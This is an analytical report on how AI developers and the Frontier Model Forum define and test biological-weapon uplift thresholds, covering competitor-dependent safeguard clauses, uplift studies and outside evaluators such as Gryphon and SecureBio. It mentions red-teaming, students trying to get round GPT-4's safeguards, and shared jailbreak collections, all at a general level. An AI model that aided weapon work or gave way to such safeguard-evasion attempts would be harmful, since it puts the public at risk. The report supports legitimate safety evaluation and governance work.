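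Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two companies to write thresholds, had also thought of the same experiment. In 2023 Anthropic suggested that it might split people with skills like those of real attackers into groups with and without a model, and compare their success. OpenAI's framework included a mock scorecard in which biology undergraduates wrote instructions for developing a biological agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT. Soon afterwards OpenAI ran a real study, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It had 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs, and the baseline was internet access alone.

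Anthropic's and OpenAI's revised frameworks treat doubtful results differently. In 2023 Anthropic planned to rely on fixed tests, but it abandoned them because they might miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold required. Since October 2024 it has had to make the case that a model is well below the threshold, and if it cannot, it acts as though the model has crossed it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews automated tests with preset warning scores. If a model stays under those scores, the group may conclude that it is below the threshold and recommend nothing further, or it can ask for deeper study. If a model's scores are reassuring but experts disagree about what they mean, Anthropic's rule pushes the company towards stronger safeguards, while OpenAI's leaves the decision to the group.

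### Did they share a source?

The companies could have ended up with similar thresholds without reading one another's frameworks if they had all read the same sources, and for the general form of the frameworks they clearly had. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its policy was "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was developing with ARC Evals, which later became METR. METR published its own primer on responsible scaling policies on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect, so Anthropic must already have known the idea. OpenAI linked to the primer in December. Google DeepMind described its framework in its announcement as following "Responsible Capability Scaling", the name used in a UK government paper on emerging safety practices.

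These sources are less helpful in explaining the novice criterion. Anthropic left it out of its threshold despite "substantial advice and collaboration" from ARC Evals, while OpenAI, which pointed to the same organisation's work, included it. Whatever the primer contributed to OpenAI's framework, a developer could adopt the idea of a scaling policy without the novice criterion.

The biosecurity literature is a more plausible source, but the companies' documents show little sign of it. Sandbrink's 2023 paper on AI and biological misuse, which the Forum later cited, came out in time to influence OpenAI's first version. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic credits it. Both of Anthropic's versions mention RAND, but for a report on protecting model weights from theft. Anthropic consulted its authors in 2023 and cited the finished report in 2024. RAND's 2024 report on AI and biological attacks came too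 late for the first Anthropic and OpenAI texts, as did the 2024 work on if-then commitments by Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic. Neither company credits Karnofsky's work in its revision.

Missing citations are weak evidence that the developers worked independently, because company policies seldom list what their drafters read. Anthropic consulted "world-class biosecurity experts" in 2023 without naming them, and it drew on commissioned research in 2024. The same few specialists may well have advised more than one developer.

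When the companies credit anyone, they mostly credit one another. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it chose which capabilities to prioritise partly based on conversations with other companies through the Forum. It also listed expert forecasters and public research, so the remark does not show how much the Forum mattered. In 2023, before it had a novice threshold, Anthropic already expected to share its unpublished biological work with "parties facing similar deployment decisions", which could only mean other developers and perhaps their partners.

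OpenAI wrote that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria for deciding which dangers to track. Four of those criteria match the four conditions in the Forum's taxonomy, and the fifth is that the danger must be measurable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0) refers readers in a footnote to METR, the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, the Forum's technical reports and the UK paper.

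None of these credits mentions the definition of a novice, so the case for direct borrowing rests on the order of publication and the similar wording. A common source could explain why all three companies worried about untrained people, but it explains less well why OpenAI changed its description of them to resemble Anthropic's.

Microsoft's scale is a clearer case of borrowing from a public document, apparently the scale OpenAI published in 2023. Its medium grade is nearly identical to OpenAI's. Its high grade, as METR quotes it, combines the same two cases as OpenAI's: an expert developing a new threat, and a person with moderate training developing a known one. After OpenAI dropped its scale in April 2025, Microsoft still had its version.

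### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Under all three revisions, a company's safeguards can also depend on what its competitors do.

In 2023 Anthropic initially ruled out moving a model to a lower safety level because of other companies' language models, since it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". Better defences or wider public access to dangerous information might justify such a move. Anthropic allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency in which a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It could then loosen its restrictions if AI would help in defence. It would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible.

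The October 2024 revision contains a much broader exception. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not include this change in its list of notable changes at the end of the document.

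OpenAI had no such clause in 2023. In 2025 it added a section on marginal risk, its term for the extra danger its own model adds when other models already exist. If a competitor develops or releases a model with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, and it must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

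Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's summary of this, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI also stated in its announcement of the revision, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, that its safeguards would remain more protective, although the line sounds like a blanket permission when read alone.

Google DeepMind's condition in February 2025 was the most general. Its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, since some measures do little for society if only one company takes them.

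The argument behind all three clauses is that an attacker will use the least protected model. If a free model with no filters can coach a novice, refusing the same request elsewhere inconveniences scientists and stops few attackers. The objection is that every company can make this argument, and once one developer relaxes its safeguards, the next can cite that as a reason to relax its own. OpenAI's stated reason for keeping stronger safeguards than the careless competitor is to avoid a "race to the bottom." Anthropic had used the same phrase in 2023 to explain why it would disregard competitors altogether.

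### An example: a rival releases an unprotected model

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a model that crosses their novice threshold, and each protects it with filters, monitoring and access checks. A fourth company then releases an equally capable model with none of these.

Anthropic and OpenAI use fixed baselines, so the new model does not change their thresholds and cannot make their own models look harmless by comparison. Both companies would still have to treat their models as dangerous, and could change only the protection that follows.

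Before lowering its safeguards in response to another company's release, Anthropic would have to decide that the release poses a serious risk to the world. Under the policy's rules for changes, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Anthropic updates the published policy before the change takes effect. The 2024 text sets no minimum for the safeguards. It also does not require Anthropic to show that total risk would stay the same, because the clause is based on the assumption that Anthropic's added share would be small. Anthropic could have acted before the release, once the other company was on course to cross the threshold. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

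OpenAI would face a harder test, though how hard depends on how many people would find the unprotected model. If 80 out of 100 untrained people who want to make a weapon would find it, OpenAI's filters still keep help from the other 20. Removing the filters could raise the number with access to such help from 80 to 100, and OpenAI could hardly claim that this was not a meaningful increase. If all 100 would find the unprotected model anyway, removing the filters would give no one new access. OpenAI cannot observe these numbers, so its decision would rest on an estimate of how attackers behave.

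OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor gives little security in this example, because the competitor has no safeguards and a single weak filter would satisfy the promise. It would matter more if the competitor had reasonable safeguards that were somewhat weaker than OpenAI's.

OpenAI could also accept somewhat weaker safeguards without formally invoking the clause on competitors. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards on any new model are sufficient, it may consider the risk that other companies' models already create, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce that judgement publicly. The group would still have to find that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

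Google DeepMind would have to decide whether one careless company is enough to meet its condition, which concerns what other developers do. In this example, two of the three others, Anthropic and OpenAI, still have strong protection. Google DeepMind would have a weak case for dropping its safeguards while they kept theirs, and a stronger one if either used its own clause first.

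## The Frontier Model Forum's statement of a common biosafety threshold

On 12 May 2025, less than a month after OpenAI revised its threshold, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members' thresholds had converged. The six companies had each written their own framework, and the Forum's brief, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, summarized in one sentence what the frameworks shared. The brief followed about nine months of published work on how to test models and how much to disclose about those tests.

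### The work that led up to the brief

By late August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had begun work on safety frameworks, which all its members had promised in Seoul to publish. It was also holding workshops and interviews on how to test models. It noted that evaluators had to choose between measuring marginal risk and measuring absolute risk, the danger a model poses regardless of what already exists. A company makes much the same choice when it picks a baseline, and the members still disagreed about that choice when the brief appeared.

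On 3 December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum answered questions from the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, about the safety of chemical and biological AI models. *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) used the institute's definition of these models, which covered specialised software such as protein design tools and models trained on biological data.

On 20 December the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy of biological evaluations, sorted by method and by subject. It described three main methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and try to get harmful help out of a model. A controlled study compares people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as internet search. Of the three, only controlled studies measure uplift directly.

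The subjects were general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and a model's ability to carry out research or weapons work on its own. The Forum divided hazardous knowledge into the steps of an attack: having the idea, designing the agent, acquiring materials, building the weapon, releasing it and amplifying its effects. It cited OpenAI's early-warning study, which had used five similar steps, as one precedent. The Forum was thus using a scheme drawn partly from one of its members five months before the brief on thresholds.

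The taxonomy ends with a list of 18 published evaluations, nine of them by Forum members (four by OpenAI, two each by Google DeepMind and Meta, and one by Anthropic). Six of the 18 included a controlled study, and five of those six were by members. So at least three companies were already comparing people with and without a model before the Forum described the practice. The list is not exhaustive, and it includes no evaluations by Amazon or Microsoft.

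The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (18 March 2025) covered who should see the results of these evaluations. The Forum recommended that developers publish the research question, general method, type of participants, main findings and limits of each study. They would share detailed threat models (accounts of who might attack and how) only with trusted networks, which could include government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. They would share the detailed design of uplift studies only within those networks, or keep it private. They would disclose a specific weakness in a model only to those who had to deal with it, such as the developer or a national security agency.

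Experts disagreed about parts of this scheme. Many wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing, such as by further training, because this helps outsiders interpret and reproduce the results. But the same details could help an attacker, so the Forum kept them in the trusted networks. Some experts also wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, developers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk, so the public would see the least evidence about these models.

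Ten days later, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information. The agreement, open only to members, covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern", including the ability to help with CBRN weapons. The Forum had spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. Under the agreement, a member could warn the others, without telling the public, that its model had begun to help with biological weapons.

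By February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on dual-use biological questions, which a scientist and an attacker might both ask. The update described no particular exchange about a model's biological abilities, though such an exchange would be confidential. The agreement came too late to explain most of the thresholds, because five of the six members had already published the wordings that the Forum quoted in May. The sixth, OpenAI, published its own 18 days after the announcement.

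Little is public about who took part in the discussions on biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) credits its working group of internal and external experts with informing the taxonomy, the reporting tiers and the threshold brief, but names none of the experts. In a footnote to the threshold brief, the Forum says only that the participants came from academia, industry and government. The Forum also lists the fields it draws on, such as virology and pandemic preparedness.

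The Forum disclosed more about a public event on frameworks that it held around the Paris summit in February 2025. It named all ten panellists, including Chris Painter of METR, and reported that the panel discussed steps towards aligning standards. Without a similar list for the biology meetings, outsiders cannot check whether the same few specialists were also advising several of the companies.

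### What the members agreed on

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the six frameworks contain "slight variations on the same core" threshold, which is significant help to people with limited scientific expertise. The Forum saw this as an "emerging consensus" on non-expert uplift. It found full agreement only that developers should measure how much their models help low-skilled people who want to make biological weapons.

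The Forum also gave a looser description of the threshold, which it attributed to AI companies and the wider biosafety community. A model crosses this threshold when its knowledge, troubleshooting or instructions meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled attackers need. Suppose a novice would succeed in twelve months without a model and in eight with one. Saving a third of the time could well meet the looser description, but it is less clear that the model has "significantly enabled" a person who would have succeeded anyway.

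The Forum's wording closely resembles Anthropic's. Both refer to "individuals or groups", use "significantly", and list obtaining, producing or deploying as alternatives. No other member's threshold in the brief's appendix has all three features. Anthropic published its version in October 2024, seven months before the brief, so the Forum probably adapted the sentence from Anthropic's policy, or both took it from an earlier discussion.

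The Forum wanted companies to use the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards, and to consider it alongside other thresholds. Crossing it would not by itself mean that a company should withhold a model. The consensus covers only what a model can do, and each company still decides when its safeguards make a release acceptable.

There was less agreement on the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) acknowledged that the frameworks do not specify which techniques suit biological risks. All six mentioned training models to refuse harmful requests and automatically monitoring inputs and outputs. Only some mentioned filtering dangerous biological information out of the training data. The Forum did not recommend a combination, because researchers were still working out how well each technique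 resists attack.

### What would count as evidence

The Forum named five capabilities as strong signs that a model may have crossed the novice threshold, and suggested tests for them. A developer would check whether the model performs each task significantly better than other available resources.

| Capability | Suggested test |
| --- | --- |
| Generating or judging ideas for biological threats, using expert-level reasoning | Red-team exercises with biosafety experts; possibly uplift studies |
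| Helping to acquire materials and equipment | Uplift studies |
| Helping to design and formulate a weapon, for example by troubleshooting protocols | Uplift studies |
| Helping to release or deploy a weapon | Uplift studies |
| Carrying out biological research and development on its own | Benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks |

Most of these are attack steps from the December taxonomy. The Forum included building a weapon under design and formulation, left out the step of amplifying the effects, and added autonomous research, which had been a separate subject.

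Two of the five capabilities, expert-level reasoning and autonomous research, are imperfect signs of novice uplift. A model might predict the results of unpublished experiments, one of the Forum's examples of expert-level reasoning, but be of little use to someone who cannot keep cells alive. Another model might produce no original ideas but be very good at helping a beginner work out why a culture has died. If a model can do the research itself, a novice may not need to be taught. The Forum recommended considering the five capabilities together.

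The Forum also advised developers not to rely on a single test, but said it was still unclear which combination of evidence would be enough. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that in June 2025, a month after the brief, the Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio were funding a large wet-lab trial with novices, but the Forum had no results to report.

The Forum also left the meaning of "significant" open. It wrote that developers must use their own judgement, which makes results hard to compare across companies, and suggested that a consensus on the word might be useful. It did not choose between fixed and current baselines either. In its June 2025 report on thresholds, it mentioned a possible compromise, in which developers would keep their safety standards as strict as those of the current ecosystem and share enough information for others to check. This would stop one company from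 falling behind the rest on safety, but the standard would drop if most companies loosened their safeguards at the same time.

### Comparing the six wordings

The appendix to the Frontier Model Forum's brief quotes the members' thresholds as they stood in May 2025. The table below compares the parts that concern people with limited skill or resources. Microsoft has two rows because two of its grades apply. Microsoft's baseline comes from the Forum's June report, and Meta's comes from both the brief and the report.

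| Company | Whom the model helps | What the help must achieve | Baseline | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Material uplift that enables the person to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Publicly available research or tools | "Reliably" |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 | Not mentioned |
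| Google DeepMind | A low-resourced actor | Significant help with dual-use scientific protocols, substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Enough ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work | What is available now, including other frontier models | "Consistently" |
| Microsoft (high) | Someone of medium skill, for example with a technical education | Meaningful uplift in developing and delivering a known CBRN threat | What is available now, including open-weight models | Not mentioned |
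| Microsoft (critical) | Someone with little skill | Significantly lower barriers to developing and delivering a known CBRN threat | What is available now, including open-weight models | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help that enables the person to create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools of 2021 | Not mentioned |

Microsoft's medium grade covers only experts. Low-skilled people appear only in its critical grade, which also covers experts making a highly dangerous new threat. At OpenAI, a model that helps novices make a known threat reaches the high threshold, the lower of the company's two.

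Part of this difference comes from the companies' labels. A person with an undergraduate science degree would be a "novice" under OpenAI's wording and have a "basic" background under Anthropic's, while Microsoft would put them in the middle of its scale. So Microsoft's high grade, rather than its critical one, is the closest match to the thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI. A study that found uplift among biology graduates would be relevant to all three companies' thresholds.

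Google DeepMind's threshold fits the Forum's sentence least well, because it is about resources and does not mention expertise. It also refers to mass casualties without naming a weapon.

Amazon and Meta are the only members that require the person to succeed reliably or consistently. This is a major difference, because a model can greatly increase a novice's chance of success even if the novice still fails most of the time. The Forum said reliability may be important in judging whether real-world harm is plausible, but left it out of the common statement.

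The companies also differ on how much of the weapon-making process a model must help with to meet the threshold. Amazon's threshold requires help with both production and deployment, and Microsoft's requires help with both development and delivery. The Forum's sentence follows Anthropic's wording, in which help with any one stage is enough, so it is broader than the thresholds Amazon and Microsoft had adopted.

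The Forum also wrote that all the thresholds describe the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". Five of them do, in those words or close variants, but Meta's quoted scenarios use none of these words and describe what the attackers would be able to do.

### One invented trial and six readings

A hypothetical trial shows how much these differences matter. Suppose 2,000 volunteers with undergraduate science degrees, but no experience working with viruses, attempt one laboratory step in producing a pathogen. Half have an AI model and the internet, and 12 percent of them succeed. The other half have only the internet, and 6 percent succeed. The uplift is six percentage points, or a factor of two. The difference between 120 successes and 60 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

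Amazon could reasonably say that the model has not crossed its threshold. The model did not enable volunteers to produce anything reliably, since 88 percent of those who used it failed, and the trial did not cover deployment. Meta could make the same argument about consistency. Meta also looks for "net new" outcomes, which people could not achieve with existing tools, and 60 volunteers completed the procedure without the model.

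Anthropic would probably have to treat the threshold as reached, because the threshold's wording does not require reliability and help with production alone can count. The hypothetical attacker has funding and up to a year, so a short trial might understate the danger. Anthropic must also make the case that a model is well below the threshold, which would be hard after the model had doubled the success rate. It could still argue that the procedure was too easy for the result to be good evidence about weapons.

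OpenAI's answer is harder to predict. Its baseline is the tools of 2021, but the trial compared the model with today's internet, which probably contains more useful material. If only 5 percent of novices would have succeeded with the older tools, the uplift under OpenAI's baseline would be seven percentage points. OpenAI would then have to decide whether a model "enables" novices when about seven in eight of them fail. Its Safety Advisory Group could recommend treating the model as high or ask for more tests.

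Microsoft would count the volunteers as medium-skilled, so the high grade applies if the uplift is meaningful. But Microsoft's baseline includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the comparison group had no AI. If a third group used a free open-weight model and 10 percent succeeded, the uplift would fall to two points, and Microsoft could decide that this was too small to be meaningful. Anthropic and OpenAI could not make the same comparison because their baselines stop at 2023 and 2021, respectively.

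Google DeepMind could not answer the question from this trial alone. The researchers chose the volunteers for their education, and if they also provided an equipped laboratory, the trial would show little about people with few resources. Google would also have to estimate how much completing one procedure adds to a person's ability to cause mass casualties. Its May 2025 wording did not specify which baseline to use for comparison.

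Each company would weigh this result with others, as the Forum recommends. But more evidence would not settle whether 12 percent is reliable enough or whether a free model belongs in the baseline, because those disagreements are about the threshold itself. A smaller trial would make the decision harder. With 50 people in each group, the same rates would mean six successes in one group and three in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

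### Did the brief record the agreement or produce it?

The six thresholds were already public, so the brief itself only recorded their similarity. The discussions behind the brief may have helped produce that similarity, but the case for this differs from company to company.

The Forum's published work on biology came too late to have influenced the novice criterion. OpenAI used the criterion in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, while the Forum's publications list has nothing specifically about biology before December 2024. Employees of OpenAI and Google could have discussed the idea through the Forum after July 2023, but nothing the Forum has published shows that they did.

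The discussions could more plausibly have influenced Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which published their frameworks after the Seoul summit, when the Forum was already working on evaluations and frameworks. OpenAI's change to "novice" in April 2025 also came while the biology group was active, and Anthropic had credited conversations through the Forum when it chose which capabilities to prioritise. The annual report does not date the group's meetings, so it is unclear whether they preceded a given company's draft.

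The meetings may have encouraged companies to include a threshold for people with limited means, but they did not give all the companies the same one. The companies chose different baselines, even though the baseline was one of the questions that members discussed most. Google DeepMind changed its "non-expert" to a "low-resourced actor" in February 2025, while the Forum was preparing its biological briefs. It had a chance to adopt the common wording in September, four months after the brief, but kept its focus on resources.

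The brief influenced people outside the companies. Within a few months, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposed a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities. It focused on chemistry and biology partly because there seemed to be more consensus on thresholds there than for many other risks, and it cited the brief, an industry body's description of its own members, as evidence. Researchers from METR and SecureBio, which already worked closely on these policies and tests, helped write the paper.

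### Who sets the limit

One objection to the brief is that AI companies write the thresholds for their own products, run many of the tests and decide how much uplift is significant. They have a commercial interest in finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, since crossing it can delay a release or require expensive safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum accepted part of this objection in June 2025. It wrote that developers can be open about their thresholds and decisions, but that deciding which risks are acceptable in return for AI's benefits requires public discussion and suitable governance. This is a reasonable reply about who should decide in the end, but each company uses its own judgement until the public or a government decides. The Forum could also point out that academics and government officials took part in the discussions behind the brief, but the brief does not record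 what they thought or whether any of them objected.

Better reporting would make that judgement easier to check. McCaslin and colleagues found that companies' reports often lack basic information about how the companies ran their tests and drew conclusions about risk from the results. For example, OpenAI used an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a public multiple-choice biology benchmark. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders cannot interpret the scores unless OpenAI documents the change well.

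Under their standard, a developer would report which results would show that a model has a dangerous capability, which would rule it out, and whether it registered these conditions in advance. In the invented trial, a company that had announced beforehand that a doubling would count could not decide afterwards that six points was too little. The standard mainly concerns benchmarks, gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, and does not cover whether the company's conclusion about risk is right.

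McCaslin and colleagues agree with the Forum that some details are too dangerous to publish. They would have developers give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the public report. The Forum's reporting tiers allow developers to share the details with government agencies and other developers, but do not require a public statement from anyone who has seen them. Outsiders would learn more under McCaslin and colleagues' approach, because someone without a stake in the product would have confirmed that the evidence exists.

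### Experts and AI agents

Another objection is that a threshold for novices does not cover experts. A model might be of little use to an untrained person but help a virologist make something worse than any known pathogen. The Forum raised this possibility in the 2025 brief, giving the example of a trained biologist who creates a dangerous new pathogen by using a model to design gene-editing experiments. It listed only Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as having thresholds beyond the common one. Anthropic's covers moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams, and OpenAI's covers experts who develop highly dangerous new threats.

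The Forum returned to the subject of experts in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, published on 31 July 2026. Biological tools are AI models and other specialised software for biology, such as a model trained on genomes that predicts the effects of genetic changes. AI agents are systems that can plan a task, operate other software and carry out many steps with little supervision. The Forum was concerned that an agent using several such tools might be more dangerous than separate tests of the agent and the tools would show.

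It described two dangers. One was that agents could lower the barriers for non-experts, because using biological tools usually requires knowledge of both biology and computing. An agent could choose a suitable tool, prepare its inputs and explain its results without making any scientific advance. It might also recreate a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software. If laboratories that accept remote orders became more automated, an agent might eventually coordinate the experiments too.

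AI agents could also raise the "ceiling of harm", meaning how dangerous a weapon a skilled group could make. The Forum suggested that they might find patterns in biological data that researchers would miss, make a biological agent more stable in the environment, or manage complex assembly. It urged developers to consider sophisticated state and non-state actors, who might also want AI agents in order to avoid detection.

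The Forum had more concrete evidence for the first danger than for the second. It cited *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), in which Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven agents at RAND. The agents could carry out initial interactions with biological tools, which might reduce the expertise a user needs. This is far from designing a weapon, and Lee and colleagues recommended testing the agents' design abilities separately. For the second danger, a higher ceiling, the Forum relied mostly on plausible mechanisms rather than experiments.

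Agents also make the novice threshold harder to apply, because an agent may do most of the work itself. A trial can still compare novices with and without an agent, but the result will reflect the agent's abilities more than what the novices have learned. The Forum warned that risk assessments often focus on how people interact with AI, while future agents may carry out parts of a biological workflow with limited human involvement. OpenAI's critical threshold had already covered a version of this case in 2025, in which a model connected to equipment can make a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

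The July 2026 brief proposed testing agents and biological tools together, monitoring the tools that agents use, and adding extra checks to high-risk work. It did not propose a common threshold for experts or for autonomous agents. Under the wordings the Forum collected in 2025, a model that greatly helped a well-funded virologist but did little for novices could cross a threshold at Anthropic, Microsoft or OpenAI without crossing those listed for Amazon and Google DeepMind.

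## Outside testers who worked for several developers

The Forum left each company to judge when a model's help to novices becomes significant. Developers have hired outside biologists for much of the work of writing the questions, scoring the answers and deciding which scores are worrying. Some of these biologists worked for several companies, so they could have spread one idea of the threshold among them. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, was working for developers before any of them had published a framework.

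### Gryphon Scientific and Anthropic

Gryphon began working with developers of language models in February 2023. Rocco Casagrande, its executive chair, described the work to a US Senate forum that December. According to his *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), Anthropic approached the firm first and asked it to red-team Anthropic's models.

Gryphon wrote several dozen questions covering each stage of a biological attack, including the planning as well as the science. It asked the models each question at least ten times, because a language model may answer differently each time. The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. Gryphon and the developers also tested versions that imitated the models of several months or a year earlier, and these versions did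 significantly worse. Casagrande inferred that the same study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk, and that a year later there might be models that could truly help an attacker.

He also said the models could help people with different levels of skill. Experienced scientists could learn about parts of an attack that scientific training does not cover. People with less training could get help with laboratory problems. One of Gryphon's staff, who had done postdoctoral work on a virus capable of causing a pandemic, rated the model's troubleshooting advice at postdoctoral level. Even people with little skill could get advice on the easiest place to start.

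Casagrande acknowledged that red-teaming could not show whether a model was more useful than a search engine or a library. RAND, working with Gryphon, therefore asked teams with similar experience to plan an attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model did significantly better on the operational part of the plan but not on the scientific part. Casagrande called the finding preliminary because few teams took part.

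Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* on 26 July 2023, the day the Forum was announced. It reported spending more than 150 hours over six months with unnamed "top biosecurity experts". The dates match Gryphon's account, so the experts probably included Gryphon's staff. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone. It thought the effect was small but growing fast, and might become a real danger within two to three years.

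Both accounts compare models with internet search, which became part of Anthropic's baseline that September. Gryphon may have supplied the idea, but the comparison is obvious. Gryphon also considered levels of skill, but these did not appear in Anthropic's threshold until October 2024, more than a year after the red-teaming.

Anthropic also hired Gryphon to map the kinds of misuse that its models should refuse to help with. Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who described scenarios well beyond weapons that kill people, such as the collapse of an ecosystem or damage to industries that depend on biology. Casagrande wanted developers to avoid a "narrow lens". Gryphon's clients did not adopt this broader view in the thresholds they later published, which are almost entirely about weapons and mass casualties.

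### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

Gryphon's best-documented work is the study that Casagrande co-authored and OpenAI published on 31 January 2024. Gryphon's specialists wrote five tasks, one for each stage of an attack, from the idea to the release of the agent. Each task concerned a different biological agent so that no one would learn a complete process.

The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and half to use the internet and GPT-4. Participants in the internet-only groups could be disqualified for using a chatbot or an AI search tool. Each person had up to five hours, and the median participant took about three.

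A Gryphon specialist with a PhD in virology scored the answers without knowing which participants had used the model. A second expert confirmed the scores, and a model then checked them. The main measures were accuracy (whether an answer contained all the key steps) and completeness (whether it contained the details needed to carry them out).

| Group | Model available | Average gain in accuracy, out of 10 | Average gain in completeness, out of 10 |
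| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | Research version of GPT-4 that does not refuse | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | Standard GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. Making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look impressive by luck, so the correction requires stronger evidence for each. OpenAI noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. It found no evidence that the model saved time, made the tasks feel easier or led to more original answers.

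With only 25 people in each group, the study could detect only very large effects. OpenAI argued that missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm, while ordinary statistical tests mainly guard against false alarms. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least eight out of ten, which it had chosen as a worrying level. On almost every task, more people reached that level with GPT-4 than without it, but again the difference was not statistically significant.

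The experts' gain in accuracy was about three and a half times the students', but the two groups had different models, so the comparison doesn't establish that developers should worry more about experts than about novices. Students spent a good deal of time trying to get round the standard model's safeguards, and about 10 percent of their conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1 percent of the experts'. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about them. The study was therefore weak evidence about the people OpenAI's threshold describes.

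OpenAI also learned that detailed instructions and troubleshooting tips were easier to find online than it had expected. Yet bioterrorism is rare, so OpenAI reasoned that laboratory access and practical expertise were more likely to be the main obstacles. This is a reason to test whether a model can supply practical knowledge, as OpenAI's later tests do.

One of those tests also came from Gryphon, which later became part of the professional services firm Deloitte. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still includes results on 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI and Gryphon wrote together about things people usually learn only by working in the field or trying a procedure themselves. OpenAI's warning level is 80 percent, the score experts would get if they gave their most common answer to every question. Astra scored 63 percent, or 90 percent when OpenAI counted every refused or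 partly answered question as correct. OpenAI thinks the test may have become too easy to be useful and is considering retiring it.

### SecureBio's work for several developers

SecureBio, a non-profit, reaches more companies than Gryphon is known to have reached, partly because it licenses ready-made tests. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) wrote in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio had begun licensing these tests to several developers, and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had cited its benchmarks in their model reports or risk policies. The best known of these benchmarks is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the Forum also helped to distribute. Others cover molecular biology, human pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, and knowledge that only a handful of specialists have.

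SecureBio also checks the quality of companies' tests, recruits experts to provide comparison scores, and assesses unreleased models. It has given several developers datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which they used to decide what to leave out of training data.

For example, SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 to assess the model for OpenAI, which turned off its biological content filters. SecureBio ran its tests and had three staff scientists, who have PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, question the versions for about 22 hours. The model scored higher than every human expert on all four knowledge tests, except for one expert on one test who had answered only two questions. Experts often answer only part of a test, so their scores are less certain than the model's.

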